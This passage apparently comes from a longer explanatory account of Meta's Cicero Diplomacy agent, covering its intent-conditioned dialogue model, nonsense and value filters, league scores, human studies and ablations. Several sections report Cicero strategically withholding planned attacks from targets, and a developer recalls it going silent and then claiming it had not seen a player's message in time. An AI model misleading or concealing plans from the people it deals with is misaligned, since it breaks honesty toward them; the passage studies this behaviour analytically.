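Cicero has to discuss its plans in English to get other players' help. A language model writes candidate messages about the planned orders, and a series of filters rejects more than half of the messages.

### A model of how players write

The dialogue model is based on R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters trained to restore damaged passages of internet text. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it further on almost all of the 12.9 million messages from webDiplomacy. It takes much the same input as the model that predicts orders from conversations, plus a few details such as the time since the last message.

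The training also has the same limitation as imitating orders. It rewards the model equally for predicting a proposal that led to its sender's defeat and one that led to a win. Setting the skill group to 5 during play favors the style of better players, but this training has no way to make the messages better than theirs.

Imitation also reproduces habits unrelated to skill. When Brown and colleagues searched the human messages for nine common pronouns, 75% of the matches were masculine and 1% were feminine. Cicero overused masculine pronouns too.

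The model also imitates its own earlier messages, so a short or incoherent message tends to lead to more of the same. Opening messages were a particular problem because there was no conversation to build on. The developers had expert players write sample openings and inserted two of them into the history as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, participants preferred the message generated with these samples 73% of the time.

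Researchers still use human messages to make newer models write more like Diplomacy players. For *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Li, Ng and colleagues had three language models of 8 to 24 billion parameters write replies in 1,000 negotiations from the webDiplomacy records. The models used tactics such as apologies, compliments and reassurance in different proportions from people. Training the models on 18,420 messages from turns that went well for the human player brought those proportions closer to the human ones. The researchers did not test whether the retrained models won more games.

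### Controlling a message with an intent

To go beyond imitation, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model one more input, the intent. They define a message's intent as the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely carry out if neither wrote anything further. It covers the current turn through the next movement turn. The model learns p(y | x, z), the probability of a message y given the situation x and the intent z. The intent comes from labels on the human messages during training and mostly from the planner during play.

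For example, suppose Cicero is playing France and its intent includes England supporting a French move to Burgundy. Meta says the message to England might be, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" The planner has already checked that the move is legal and worthwhile, so the dialogue model only has to put the request into words.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this control with a single position in which Cicero plays England. They gave the dialogue model three different plans and had it write to three players:

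| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help with Denmark next year |
| Land in Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
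| Land in Norway and support France into Belgium to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks whether Germany will block Russia | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |

Russia gets exactly the same question under the second and third plans, although only the second includes a hostile move into the Barents Sea. The intent makes a message fit the planned orders, but the dialogue model determines which of those orders the message mentions.

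The researchers considered richer intents that would also set the tone, focus on particular orders or cover other players' moves. These would have been harder to label in the human data and harder for the planner to choose. They would also have been more likely to give the dialogue model inputs unlike its training data. As a result, Cicero has little control over asking questions, explaining its moves or revealing information strategically, and does these things mostly by imitating people.

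### Labeling the human messages

The game records contain no intents, so the researchers had to infer one for every message. The orders the two players submitted at the end of the turn would be the simplest label, but they don't match the message if the sender was lying or the players changed their plans later in the conversation.

The researchers instead trained an intent model to predict orders from conversations, and used it to estimate what the players would have done if they had stopped talking right after each message:

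1. For each turn in the records, a dialogue model estimates how likely a player would be to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." This estimate is the turn's lie score.
2. The researchers remove the 5% of turns with the highest lie scores and train the intent model on the rest.
3. To label a message, they cut off the conversation just after it. They then add two artificial messages in which each player tells the other, "I've entered those orders."
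4. The intent model predicts both players' orders, which become the label. For the sender, it uses all of the sender's conversations up to that point. For the recipient, it uses only the conversation between the two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

Suppose England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France answers that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support it there. The final orders therefore show a supported move to Holland, which would be a misleading label for England's first question. When the conversation is cut off after that question and the artificial agreement is added, the intent model predicts that the French army will stay in Belgium with English support, which is what England asked about.

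The method also changes what the dialogue model learns from lies. If England promises support and then attacks, labeling the promise with England's final orders would teach the model to write friendly promises when the plan is to attack. The intent model should instead label the promise with the promised support. As long as that label is right, the dialogue model trains on a message that matches its intent, even though the player lied.

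The lie score depends on how people react, so no one has to mark lies by hand. But it will tend to miss lies that the victim never noticed, and it may remove honest turns in which a plan failed and someone felt cheated. The developers chose the 5% cutoff, and it is not an estimate of how often people lie.

To check the labels, the researchers wrote down the orders that 194 messages referred to and counted how often the predicted orders included them. They added the improvements one at a time:

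| Intent model | Correct labels | Approximate errors in 194 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% | 45 |
| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations | 87% | 25 |
| With artificial agreement messages | 93% | 14 |
| Trained only on turns judged truthful | 97% | 6 |

Removing the suspicious turns corrected only about eight more labels, so its benefit is less certain than the overall improvement from 77% to 97%. The test also checked only the orders mentioned in a message, so the rest of the label, which covers all of both players' units, could still be wrong.

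### Choosing what to propose

Cicero's own part of the intent is the set of orders it currently plans to submit. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this makes Cicero as honest and as easy to coordinate with as possible, but Cicero might also tell a player that it plans to attack them. A hostile intent is also an unusual input for the dialogue model, because people rarely announce attacks to their targets.

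The recipient's part is closer to a suggestion than a prediction, because Cicero picks the orders for the recipient that would give Cicero the highest expected score. It chooses only from orders that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely option, both in the planner's prediction of what the recipient will play and in a separate imitation model's prediction of what the next message will be about.

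Here is an invented example. Cicero is Austria and plans to move from Vienna to Bohemia, and Italy has an army in Tyrolia:

| Italy's order for the army | Planner's probability | Probability as a subject of talk | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Munich | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Support Austria into Bohemia | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Move to Piedmont | 15% | 2% | 23% |
| Withdraw to Venice | 2% | 20% | 24% |

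The minimum is 5% for the planner's probability and 4% for the probability that people would discuss the move. Withdrawing to Venice would help Cicero most, but it fails the first test because Italy has little reason to do it. The move to Piedmont fails the second because people seldom discuss it in such a conversation. Munich and Bohemia remain, and Cicero asks for support into Bohemia, although an attack on Munich is more likely. If no orders pass both tests, Cicero uses the ones people would be most likely to discuss.

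The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. The same imitation model fills in the orders for later turns, taking the current plan as given. Brown and colleagues explain that this saved time, and that careful choices matter less when the future position is so uncertain. So when Cicero discusses next year's campaign, it describes what people would probably do after the current plan, and no search has checked whether those later moves are good.

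### How experts rated the messages

To find out whether this information improved the messages, Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model. One used only the conversation, another also used the game state, and the full version used intents as well. Two expert players rated messages from each version in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Information used | Fits the game state | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
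|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| With the game state | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| With the game state and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the messages people sent, and lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step.

Adding the game state mainly prevented mistakes about the board, while adding intents mainly prevented messages that conflicted with the plan. With intents, the number of conflicting messages fell from 21 to 9 out of 126, or from 17% to 7%. The number of high-quality messages rose by ten, though this could partly be due to chance.

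The experts were among the paper's authors. They did not know which version had written each message, but they had chosen the situations themselves, looking for interesting ones. "High quality" meant notably good compared with what an average human would write, so the messages outside the 37% were not necessarily bad.

The team never tried the simpler versions on people. Emily Dinan, one of the researchers, wrote on Reddit from the MetaAI_Official account that such an agent would probably have frustrated players, who would have refused to cooperate and quickly recognized it as an AI.

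Messages that experts rate well may also fail to persuade. Wongkamjan and colleagues organized 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, in which Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time, about half the rate for people's suggestions to each other.

### Rejecting nonsense

Even with an intent, the dialogue model often wrote messages that made no sense on the board. In *AutoReply*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) had experienced players check messages from Diplomacy agents playing against copies of themselves, and the players marked 12% as nonsense. In one, Germany says it will move a fleet to the Helgoland Bight so that it can take Belgium, but the move doesn't help with Belgium. In another, Russia asks whether Germany is coming from Norway or the Barents Sea, although Germany has no unit in the Barents Sea. These messages look reasonable to anyone who isn't following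 the board.

Cicero sent well over a hundred messages per game, so even a low error rate would have produced several mistakes in every game. In ten league games played by a development version, experts labeled 15% of messages as nonsense.

The main defense was a set of 16 classifiers trained to distinguish real human messages from altered or artificial ones. The researchers produced the bad examples in several ways:

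- They replaced names, for example changing "Move to Paris" to "Move to Picardy."
- They deleted one to three earlier messages from the conversation, so that the reply no longer followed from it.
- They hid half the words in a message and had a model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation.
- They had a model with very little information write whole messages, or complete a sentence after a word such as "because."
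- They made extra examples with numbers and negations, since the dialogue model often miscounted units and confused "can" with "can't."

Each classifier estimates the probability that a message is nonsense, and Cicero rejects the message if any estimate exceeds that classifier's threshold. On a test set of 362 messages, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense. In live play, they rejected 53% of candidate messages.

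Many of the rejected messages were probably fine. Of the 1,448 messages used to set the thresholds, 24% were nonsense, and the classifiers caught 90% of these. But they rejected 63% of all messages, so they must have rejected about 55% of the sensible ones. This was tolerable because Cicero could generate another message. The greater danger was that the filters would let through too many bland replies such as "ok," which are rarely wrong. Brown and colleagues found that filtering shortened the median message by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

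Shi and colleagues also had trouble detecting nonsense. Their best conventional classifier caught 73% of it, but only about a quarter of the messages it flagged were nonsense. They also tried using the dialogue model to check its own messages. If the model gives a high probability to a reply like "I don't understand your messages," the message is probably flawed, much as a likely accusation of lying raises a turn's lie score. With 2,805 such replies, found by an automatic search, this method worked about as well overall as the conventional classifier.

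Simpler rules dealt with other problems. In a sample of 1,330 candidate messages, they rejected 10% for being too short and 3.8% for repeating an earlier message. The developers also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game," because the model tended to invent details about its personal life and past games. Ordinary filters for offensive language didn't work because messages like "Let's attack France" are normal in Diplomacy, so the developers made their own list of insults, which the model rarely used.

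### Matching the plan without giving it away

Another filter screens out messages that contradict Cicero's plan. It estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders from the conversation, with and without the candidate message, and rejects the message if it lowers that probability by more than 0.005. For example, if Cicero plans to attack Trieste and the message "I'll stay out of Trieste" would lower the estimated probability of the attack from 10% to 4%, the filter rejects the message.

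The researchers set the threshold using 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) but also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 for every contradiction caught. Contradictions would fall from about 2% of messages to 0.9%, though this estimate may be optimistic because it uses the same messages that set the threshold. An expert who reviewed filtered messages from five games between copies of Cicero found that most were not clear contradictions, but that many were "generic waffle" and the dialogue was better without them. In live play, this filter rejected 19% of candidates.

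Matching the plan creates the opposite problem when the recipient is the target. Brown and colleagues compare it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce that they are about to play rock. The value filter therefore estimates how each message would affect Cicero's results:

1. The dialogue model writes eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, Cicero predicts the recipient's orders as if it had sent the message, using the same pairwise planning as before.
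3. It calculates the expected score of its own planned orders against that prediction.
4. If the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.7 percentage points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero drops the worst three and picks one of the others at random.

Suppose Cicero plans to attack Munich and is writing to Germany. One candidate message mentions the attack, so Germany would probably defend, and Cicero's expected score would be 18%. Another candidate is a question about Germany's plans for Scandinavia, which leaves the expected score at 21%. The first message would probably be among the three that Cicero drops.

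A message can affect this estimate only by changing what the recipient is likely to do, and planning discounts orders that would be bad for the recipient. An offer that is too good to be true therefore does little to raise the estimate. The researchers set the minimum difference so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. They had it drop the worst messages instead of always choosing the best one because they mainly wanted to prevent serious blunders without restricting the conversation too much.

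In 127 situations where the filter would have acted, experts compared a message it kept with one it dropped. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% expected by chance.

The two filters make it hard for Cicero to discuss a planned attack with the target. A denial makes the planned orders look less likely, and a warning lowers their value. A message about something else can pass both filters. Noam Brown said in the Reddit discussion that Cicero "might strategically withhold details" of its plans from a player it intends to attack.

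### A contradiction that got through

In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy agreed. Later in the conversation, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy planned to hold there. Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested the move. When Italy added that it would hold in Venice, Cicero replied that all was well.

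Brown and colleagues don't explain what caused this mistake. The plan may have changed, since Cicero recomputes its intents whenever it sends or receives a message. The plan-matching filter compares a message only with the current plan, so it can accept one that contradicts an earlier plan. The nonsense classifiers take the conversation as input and should have caught the contradiction, but they miss some nonsense.

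### When to write, and to whom

Cicero also has to decide when to send a message. It would lose allies if it wrote too rarely, and it could repeat itself or reveal that it was a machine if it wrote too often. Brown and colleagues trained a scheduling model on the human records to predict whether to write to each of the other six players and how long to wait before doing so.

Plain imitation also worked poorly for deciding when to send messages. The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a model that copied typical behavior would have missed chances to coordinate. The records also didn't show when turns began and ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or even after it. The developers therefore used the model only to decide whether to send a message. If the model put the probability of sending nothing more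 at 75% or higher, Cicero sent nothing. Otherwise, it sent a message after 15 seconds, or once planning and writing were finished if they took longer. On 59 messages that annotators had marked as needing a reply or not, this rule was right 92% of the time, although the researchers had used the same messages to choose the threshold.

The scheduling model had no access to Cicero's intents, so Cicero could stay silent when its plan depended on another player's help. Two extra rules made up for this. Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn during the first two years. After that, it wrote to a player whenever its initial plan had the two of them helping each other or attacking the same opponent. The second rule applied to at least one player on about two thirds of the later turns but accounted for less than 16% of the messages in that period.

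The team originally wanted to play games with 24-hour turns instead of five-minute ones, but those games could take months to finish. Dinan said on Reddit that people write much longer messages in them and would have had more time to question Cicero's mistakes.

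## How Cicero did against people

Cicero played 40 games from August to October 2022 in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, where five-minute negotiation periods allowed games to finish within two hours. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero faced 82 different people, sent 5,277 messages and averaged 25.8% of the score, while its opponents averaged 12.4%.

### Reading the league scores

Cicero averaged 25.8%, which left 74.2% for the other six players, or 12.4% each. Any player who averages more than 25% scores more than double the average of the others, so a comparison with an even share is more informative. An even share among seven players is 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

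The supplement to the paper lists the average score and number of games for everyone who played with Cicero. Nine people had higher averages:

| Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 37.3% to 49.2% | 1 each |
| 6 | 35.1% | 11 |
| 7 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 8 | 30.4% | 4 |
| 9 | 27.5% | 2 |
| 10 (Cicero) | 25.8% | 40 |
| 11 | 24.5% | 6 |

Six of the nine players ranked above Cicero played only one game, which is weak evidence of skill. Of the 82 opponents, 37 played one game, with scores from zero to 49%. Without them, Cicero ranked fourth of 46, which is the "top 10%" in the paper's abstract. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it ranked second.

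Cicero's average is uncertain too. Bakhtin and colleagues give margins for simulated games in which a version of Cicero had the same average, and these imply a standard deviation of about 25 points in its scores. Over 40 games, that would mean a standard error of about four points. Cicero's lead of 11.5 points over an even share is nearly three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games could have been stronger than Cicero or just luckier, and the same goes for the person just below Cicero, who played six. The league is good evidence that Cicero was well above average in this group, but it doesn't show who was best.

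The ranking also favors Cicero slightly, because everyone else on the list had to play against Cicero in every game, and Cicero never had to play against itself.

The 18 people who played at least five games with Cicero filled 129 of the 240 opposing seats, and their scores averaged 14.4%, almost exactly an even share. The other 64 people averaged about 10%. Cicero and the regular players probably both scored higher because they faced these occasional players.

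Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The 21 participants could play up to six games each and were ranked by the average of their best three scores, which favored those who played more games. For example, someone who scored 60%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% would be ranked on 40%, although their average across all six games was 22%. Only six participants played five or more games. Eight games have 56 seats, so the other 15 participants had at most 26 seats between them, an average of fewer than two each. First place was a good result, but most participants played too few games to have much chance of winning the tournament.

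### What "human level" covers

Bakhtin and colleagues describe the result as "strong human-level performance." The league supports this for short, anonymous games against a mixed group of online players. Players couldn't see each other's usernames, so nobody carried a reputation from one game to the next. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but not which of these games included an AI. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed the AI, although one player later said they suspected one of Cicero's accounts. The researchers think players missed Cicero's mistakes partly because of the time pressure and partly because people make similar ones.

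Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *On the Diplomacy AI*, argued that much of Cicero's advantage came from this format. Five minutes is very little time for a person to think and write to six others, but Cicero could send all of them detailed messages. Anonymity also helped, because it kept opponents from knowing how Cicero responded to betrayal. People often devote the rest of a game to punishing someone who betrayed them, and the fear of this discourages betrayal. According to Mowshowitz, Cicero mostly didn't retaliate, which left its units free for more useful moves, while its opponents still had reason to fear retaliation. If they had known, they could have attacked it whenever they saw an opening. Mowshowitz did not expect Cicero to do well at a world championship with full-length turns.

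Zvi Mowshowitz also called Cicero's tactics mediocre and its strategy lousy, mainly on the basis of one recorded game between a person and six copies of Cicero. One of the paper's authors, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, objected in the comments on Mowshowitz's blog. The author wrote that expert players considered the strategy and tactics extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in the dialogue. The author also thought the 1908 end date had hurt Cicero, because it handled endgames well. Later games with people support the author's view of the tactics, but they don't settle how Cicero would do over longer games or against people who know its habits.

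Another advantage, according to *On the Diplomacy AI*, is that people tend to reveal an attack by going silent and Cicero didn't. But Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, remembers that it did sometimes go silent. In the account Dharna and colleagues collected, he explains that when Cicero planned something a player would dislike, the value filter could reject every candidate message, so Cicero wrote nothing. It often began the next turn by apologizing for not having seen the player's message in time. This worked surprisingly well, though not if Cicero tried it several times with the same player.

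Silence could also backfire. In the recorded game, the human player, as Russia, got no reply from Austria and feared an attack. Russia therefore broke an agreement to keep Galicia empty, and nearly lost the game because of the war that followed.

### Coordination in the league

Meta's announcement makes a further claim, that people "often favored working with CICERO" over other human players. The orders from the league don't show this. Bakhtin and colleagues' comparison of Cicero's orders with those of people and Diplodocus-High covers several kinds of support, with these averages per game:

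| Orders | Supports given to others | Supports given to others' moves | Coordinated support moves | Supports that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero before the talks | 5.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The last two columns include support that a player received.

Cicero supported other players as often as people did, but its support matched an actual move less often. Its support per unit may also have been lower than people's, because it scored higher and so probably had more units than its average opponent. Updating its orders during the talks closed about a third of the gap in coordinated moves between Cicero and people. Diplodocus-High would have given the most support with the least effect, since it had to guess what the others were planning.

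These counts don't measure which partners people preferred. A player might like working with Cicero and still coordinate poorly with it. But if people had generally favored Cicero, their orders should have matched Cicero's at least as often as they matched other people's.

### Games against players who knew about the AI

In the most detailed independent test, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with players who knew that AI was taking part. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Games usually ended after 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for each turn instead of the league's five. Players entered their planned orders and marked both their own lies and the incoming messages they believed were lies.

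Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. Cicero won in 20% of its seats and people won in 6% of theirs, compared with the 14% expected by chance. If winning depended only on the number of seats, Cicero would win 20 or more games in only about one out of a hundred 24-game series.

Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average whichever power it played:

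| Power | People | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people kept up with Cicero when playing Italy because Italy requires careful coordination of armies and fleets. The differences between powers are rough estimates, since there were only 69 human seats across the seven powers, including five for England. The overall gap is easier to trust. With every power weighted equally, Cicero averaged 6.0 centers and people averaged 3.3.

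Cicero's strength in the league therefore didn't depend entirely on secrecy or five-minute turns. But the people in these games were usually outnumbered, which made it hard for them to unite against the AI. A single copy of Cicero among six people who knew about it could do worse.

Players also guessed which opponents were Cicero. The researchers scored the guesses with the F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. The score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know such agents exist. However, about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measures how well players detected Cicero, a player who accused everyone would get about 0.8. The score may have risen because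 players learned to recognize Cicero or because they became more willing to accuse opponents. In a survey with 42 responses, only 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

### Separating tactics from talk

Did Cicero win because of its moves or its messages? Wongkamjan and colleagues first tested this without people, in 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, four copies played silently and three could send messages. The researchers varied what those three could send, with 60 games for each condition:

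- all of Cicero's usual messages;
- only messages about game actions;
- random messages from old games, matched by sender, recipient and year.

The content of the messages made little difference. Players restricted to messages about actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centers than those sending random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

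This is limited evidence about people because the recipients were copies of Cicero, whose planner discounts messages that don't fit the sender's interests. People may respond more to what others write. The confidence interval also includes a gain of almost a full center, which is substantial when the average player holds about five. The researchers planned a more direct test of five to ten games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves.

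Analyzing Cicero's games with people required knowing which orders each message promised or suggested. Annotators converted 8,878 passages from human games into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation that breaks a sentence down into actions and participants. About half of the passages contained nothing about moves. A language model trained on these examples then converted the messages from Cicero's games, scoring 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators.

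A program compared the results with the orders and counted a commitment as broken if the sender promised an order but didn't submit it. It also checked whether suggestions had changed the recipient's planned orders. About 8% of messages contained a suggestion, for both people and Cicero.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
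| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

People persuaded each other more often than Cicero persuaded them. They may have made better arguments, but they may also have preferred to cooperate with other humans against the AI. People's suggestions to Cicero succeeded about as often as Cicero's suggestions to people.

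Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, partly because people broke commitments in a larger share of their messages. The raw counts are closer. In the same set of relationships, Cicero broke 53 commitments to people and people broke 63 to Cicero. Cicero's rate is lower largely because it wrote more messages.

The detector was also unreliable. In a check of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and an expert agreed with 20 of those flags. It missed another eight messages that the expert considered lies. It can't detect false promises of friendship, and it counts an honest change of plan as a broken commitment. A difference of ten between two of its counts is too small to show who was more faithful.

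Players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, catching only five of the 45 that people told each other and wrongly suspecting 157 other messages. Their suspicion is weak evidence that Cicero lied, although it could still have made them less willing to cooperate. In the survey, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently and 17% agreed that the AIs did. About half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% who said the same of other players.

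*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which presents a way to test language models at the game, cites this research as showing that Cicero's success came mainly from strategy. The games with people fit that explanation, since Cicero won more often despite being less persuasive. But they don't show how much its messages contributed, because Cicero always played with its full language abilities.

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) adds some evidence from a later experiment, in which 41 people played in 12 more games and Cicero again filled the empty seats. Cicero won eight of the games. On each turn, the researchers randomly assigned each human player to receive Cicero's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither.

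Move advice alone was associated with slightly larger gains in supply centers, message advice alone with worse results, and both together with the largest gains. Novices, who had never played before, accepted 33% of the suggested moves but only 6% of the suggested messages. Experienced players accepted 6% of the moves and 3% of the messages. With both kinds of advice, novices played at about the level of experienced players.

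Players often reworded the suggested messages, so the messages may have been useful despite their low acceptance rate. Gu and colleagues also found that Cicero sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted to ally with.

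## How much came from imitation and how much from planning

Cicero played in the league only as a complete system. To find out what each part contributed, Bakhtin and colleagues removed or changed the parts one at a time and had the resulting agents play simulated games. The results show fairly clearly how much the parts mattered in games among programs, but they are much less certain evidence of how much the parts mattered in games with people.

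### Taking Cicero apart

In each test, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another. The single copy played each of the seven powers 40 times, for 280 games in total. Every game ended after 1908, as in the league. An agent as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%.

The opponents were either six Ciceros or six imitation agents. An imitation agent chose its orders and the intents behind its messages by predicting what a highly rated human would do. It could therefore negotiate about a specific plan, but it did not use search to check whether the plan was good.

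| The single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | Not tested |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | Not tested |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
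| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| The same, without intents or filters | 52.0% | Not tested |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, sending no messages | 1.1% | Not tested |
| Imitation agent, sending about four times as many messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Diplodocus-High, the no-press agent | 11.3% | Not tested |

All margins of error are below two points. Two entries are exactly 14.3% because seven copies of one agent must share the score equally. The researchers tested fewer agents against Cicero because running six copies of it took so much computing power.

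The standard Cicero in these tests differs slightly from the one that played in the league. The league player followed a rule of writing after about 15 seconds instead of waiting for the delay its scheduling model predicted, and so sent about four times as many messages. The researchers turned this rule off in the standard version to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer, so the version that sends more messages is closer to the league player.

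### What planning and self-play added

A lone Cicero scored more than twice an even share against six imitation agents, while a lone imitation agent scored less than a third of an even share against six Ciceros. Cicero came out ahead in both tests, so it was clearly the stronger player. If it had come out ahead in only one, the other agent might have lost because it was playing among unfamiliar partners, like the two DORA agents that each did badly among copies of the other.

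The version with a value function from human games splits Cicero's advantage into two steps:

| | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Gain from planning with human-only values | 11.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Further gain from self-play | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |

Against imitation agents, planning accounts for about two thirds of the improvement and self-play for one third. Against Ciceros, planning accounts for 38% and self-play for 62%. This is probably because imitation agents make many mistakes that an agent can detect even with a rough value function. Ciceros make fewer mistakes and are better at punishing a player who misjudges a position, so accurate values matter more.

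How much credit each step deserves therefore depends on the opponents, and the two steps also overlap. Self-play training used a form of planning on every turn, so some of the credit for the better value function belongs to planning. Cicero also takes some of its candidate orders from the self-play policy. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the test as removing the self-play "models," which may include this policy, so some of the six points may come from better candidate orders rather than better value estimates.

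Planning could have helped Cicero by choosing better orders or by choosing better things to propose. The version without intents separates these effects, because it still planned its orders but its dialogue model wrote messages without being given a plan. Against six Ciceros, it averaged 14.5%, almost the same as the full system, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Against imitation agents, it did no worse than the full system. In these simulations, the measurable benefit of planning therefore came from choosing better orders.

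None of these tests measures what imitation contributed, because every version of Cicero relied on it. Imitation supplied Cicero's English, many of its candidate orders, its predictions of other players and the policy that self-play was kept close to. An agent without imitation could not negotiate with people at all, so it makes little sense to measure imitation's contribution by subtracting one score from another.

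The closest comparison is between DORA and Diplodocus-High in the no-press tournament. Both agents planned, but Diplodocus-High, which was trained with human data, scored about twice as much as DORA, even though the game involved no language. Imitation in Cicero is better understood as something its planning depended on than as a separate contribution to the score.

### What talking added

The same tests show what happened when agents stopped sending messages or sent more of them. These scores are all against six imitation agents:

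| | No messages | Usual number | About four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 1.1% | 14.3% | 23.6% |
| Cicero | 13.7% | 32.0% | 50.4% |
| Cicero's advantage | 12.6 points | 17.7 points | 26.8 points |

A silent Cicero did about as well as an imitation agent that talked. Silence lowered Cicero's score by 18.3 points, slightly more than planning and self-play had raised it above the imitation agent's. A silent imitation agent was nearly always close to elimination.

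Talking and planning also reinforced each other. Cicero's advantage grew with the number of messages, perhaps because a planner can make better use of an ally's goodwill. Because of this interaction, each one's share of the credit depends on which is added first. Going from a silent imitation agent to a talking Cicero raises the score by 30.9 points. If planning is added first, it adds 12.6 points and talking adds the other 18.3. If talking is added first, it adds 13.2 and planning adds 17.7.

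The silent Cicero still read the messages it received. When the researchers also made it ignore them, its score fell from 13.7% to 10.8%, a drop that could be partly due to chance. Without language, Cicero is apparently about as strong as Diplodocus-High, the agent that led the no-press tournament, which also ignores messages and scored 11.3%.

But Diplodocus-High averaged 27% in that tournament, where everyone was silent. An earlier planner by Jacob and colleagues had averaged more than 50% against six imitation agents that could not talk, while a silent planner scored less than an even share (one seventh) against six that could. The opponents differed in other ways too, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the value of talking is defensive, because a player who stays silent while the other six can make agreements is the easiest target.

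Communication mattered less among planners, but it still had an effect. Against six Ciceros, the version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5%, which is 3.8 points below an even share. The margin of error is about one point, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Wongkamjan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the content of messages hardly affected results in their 180 games among Ciceros. Both findings can be right, because Wongkamjan and colleagues compared different kinds of messages, including random ones, while the version in this test also couldn't read what others wrote. A planner may benefit more from reading the other players' proposals than from sending messages of its own.

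### Why more messages brought higher scores

Agents score much higher when they can talk to imitation agents, but this gain is a misleading measure of negotiating skill. Bakhtin and colleagues found that an agent's score against these opponents correlated almost perfectly with the number of messages it sent, whatever the messages contained.

The version without nonsense filters shows why this is a problem. Removing the filters lets an agent send more messages, including more that make no sense. Cicero's score still rose from 32.0% to 35.8%, although a difference of that size could be chance. Removing the intents along with all the filters gave a similar result. When Cicero was already sending four times as many messages, it scored 52.0% without intents and filters and 50.4% with them.

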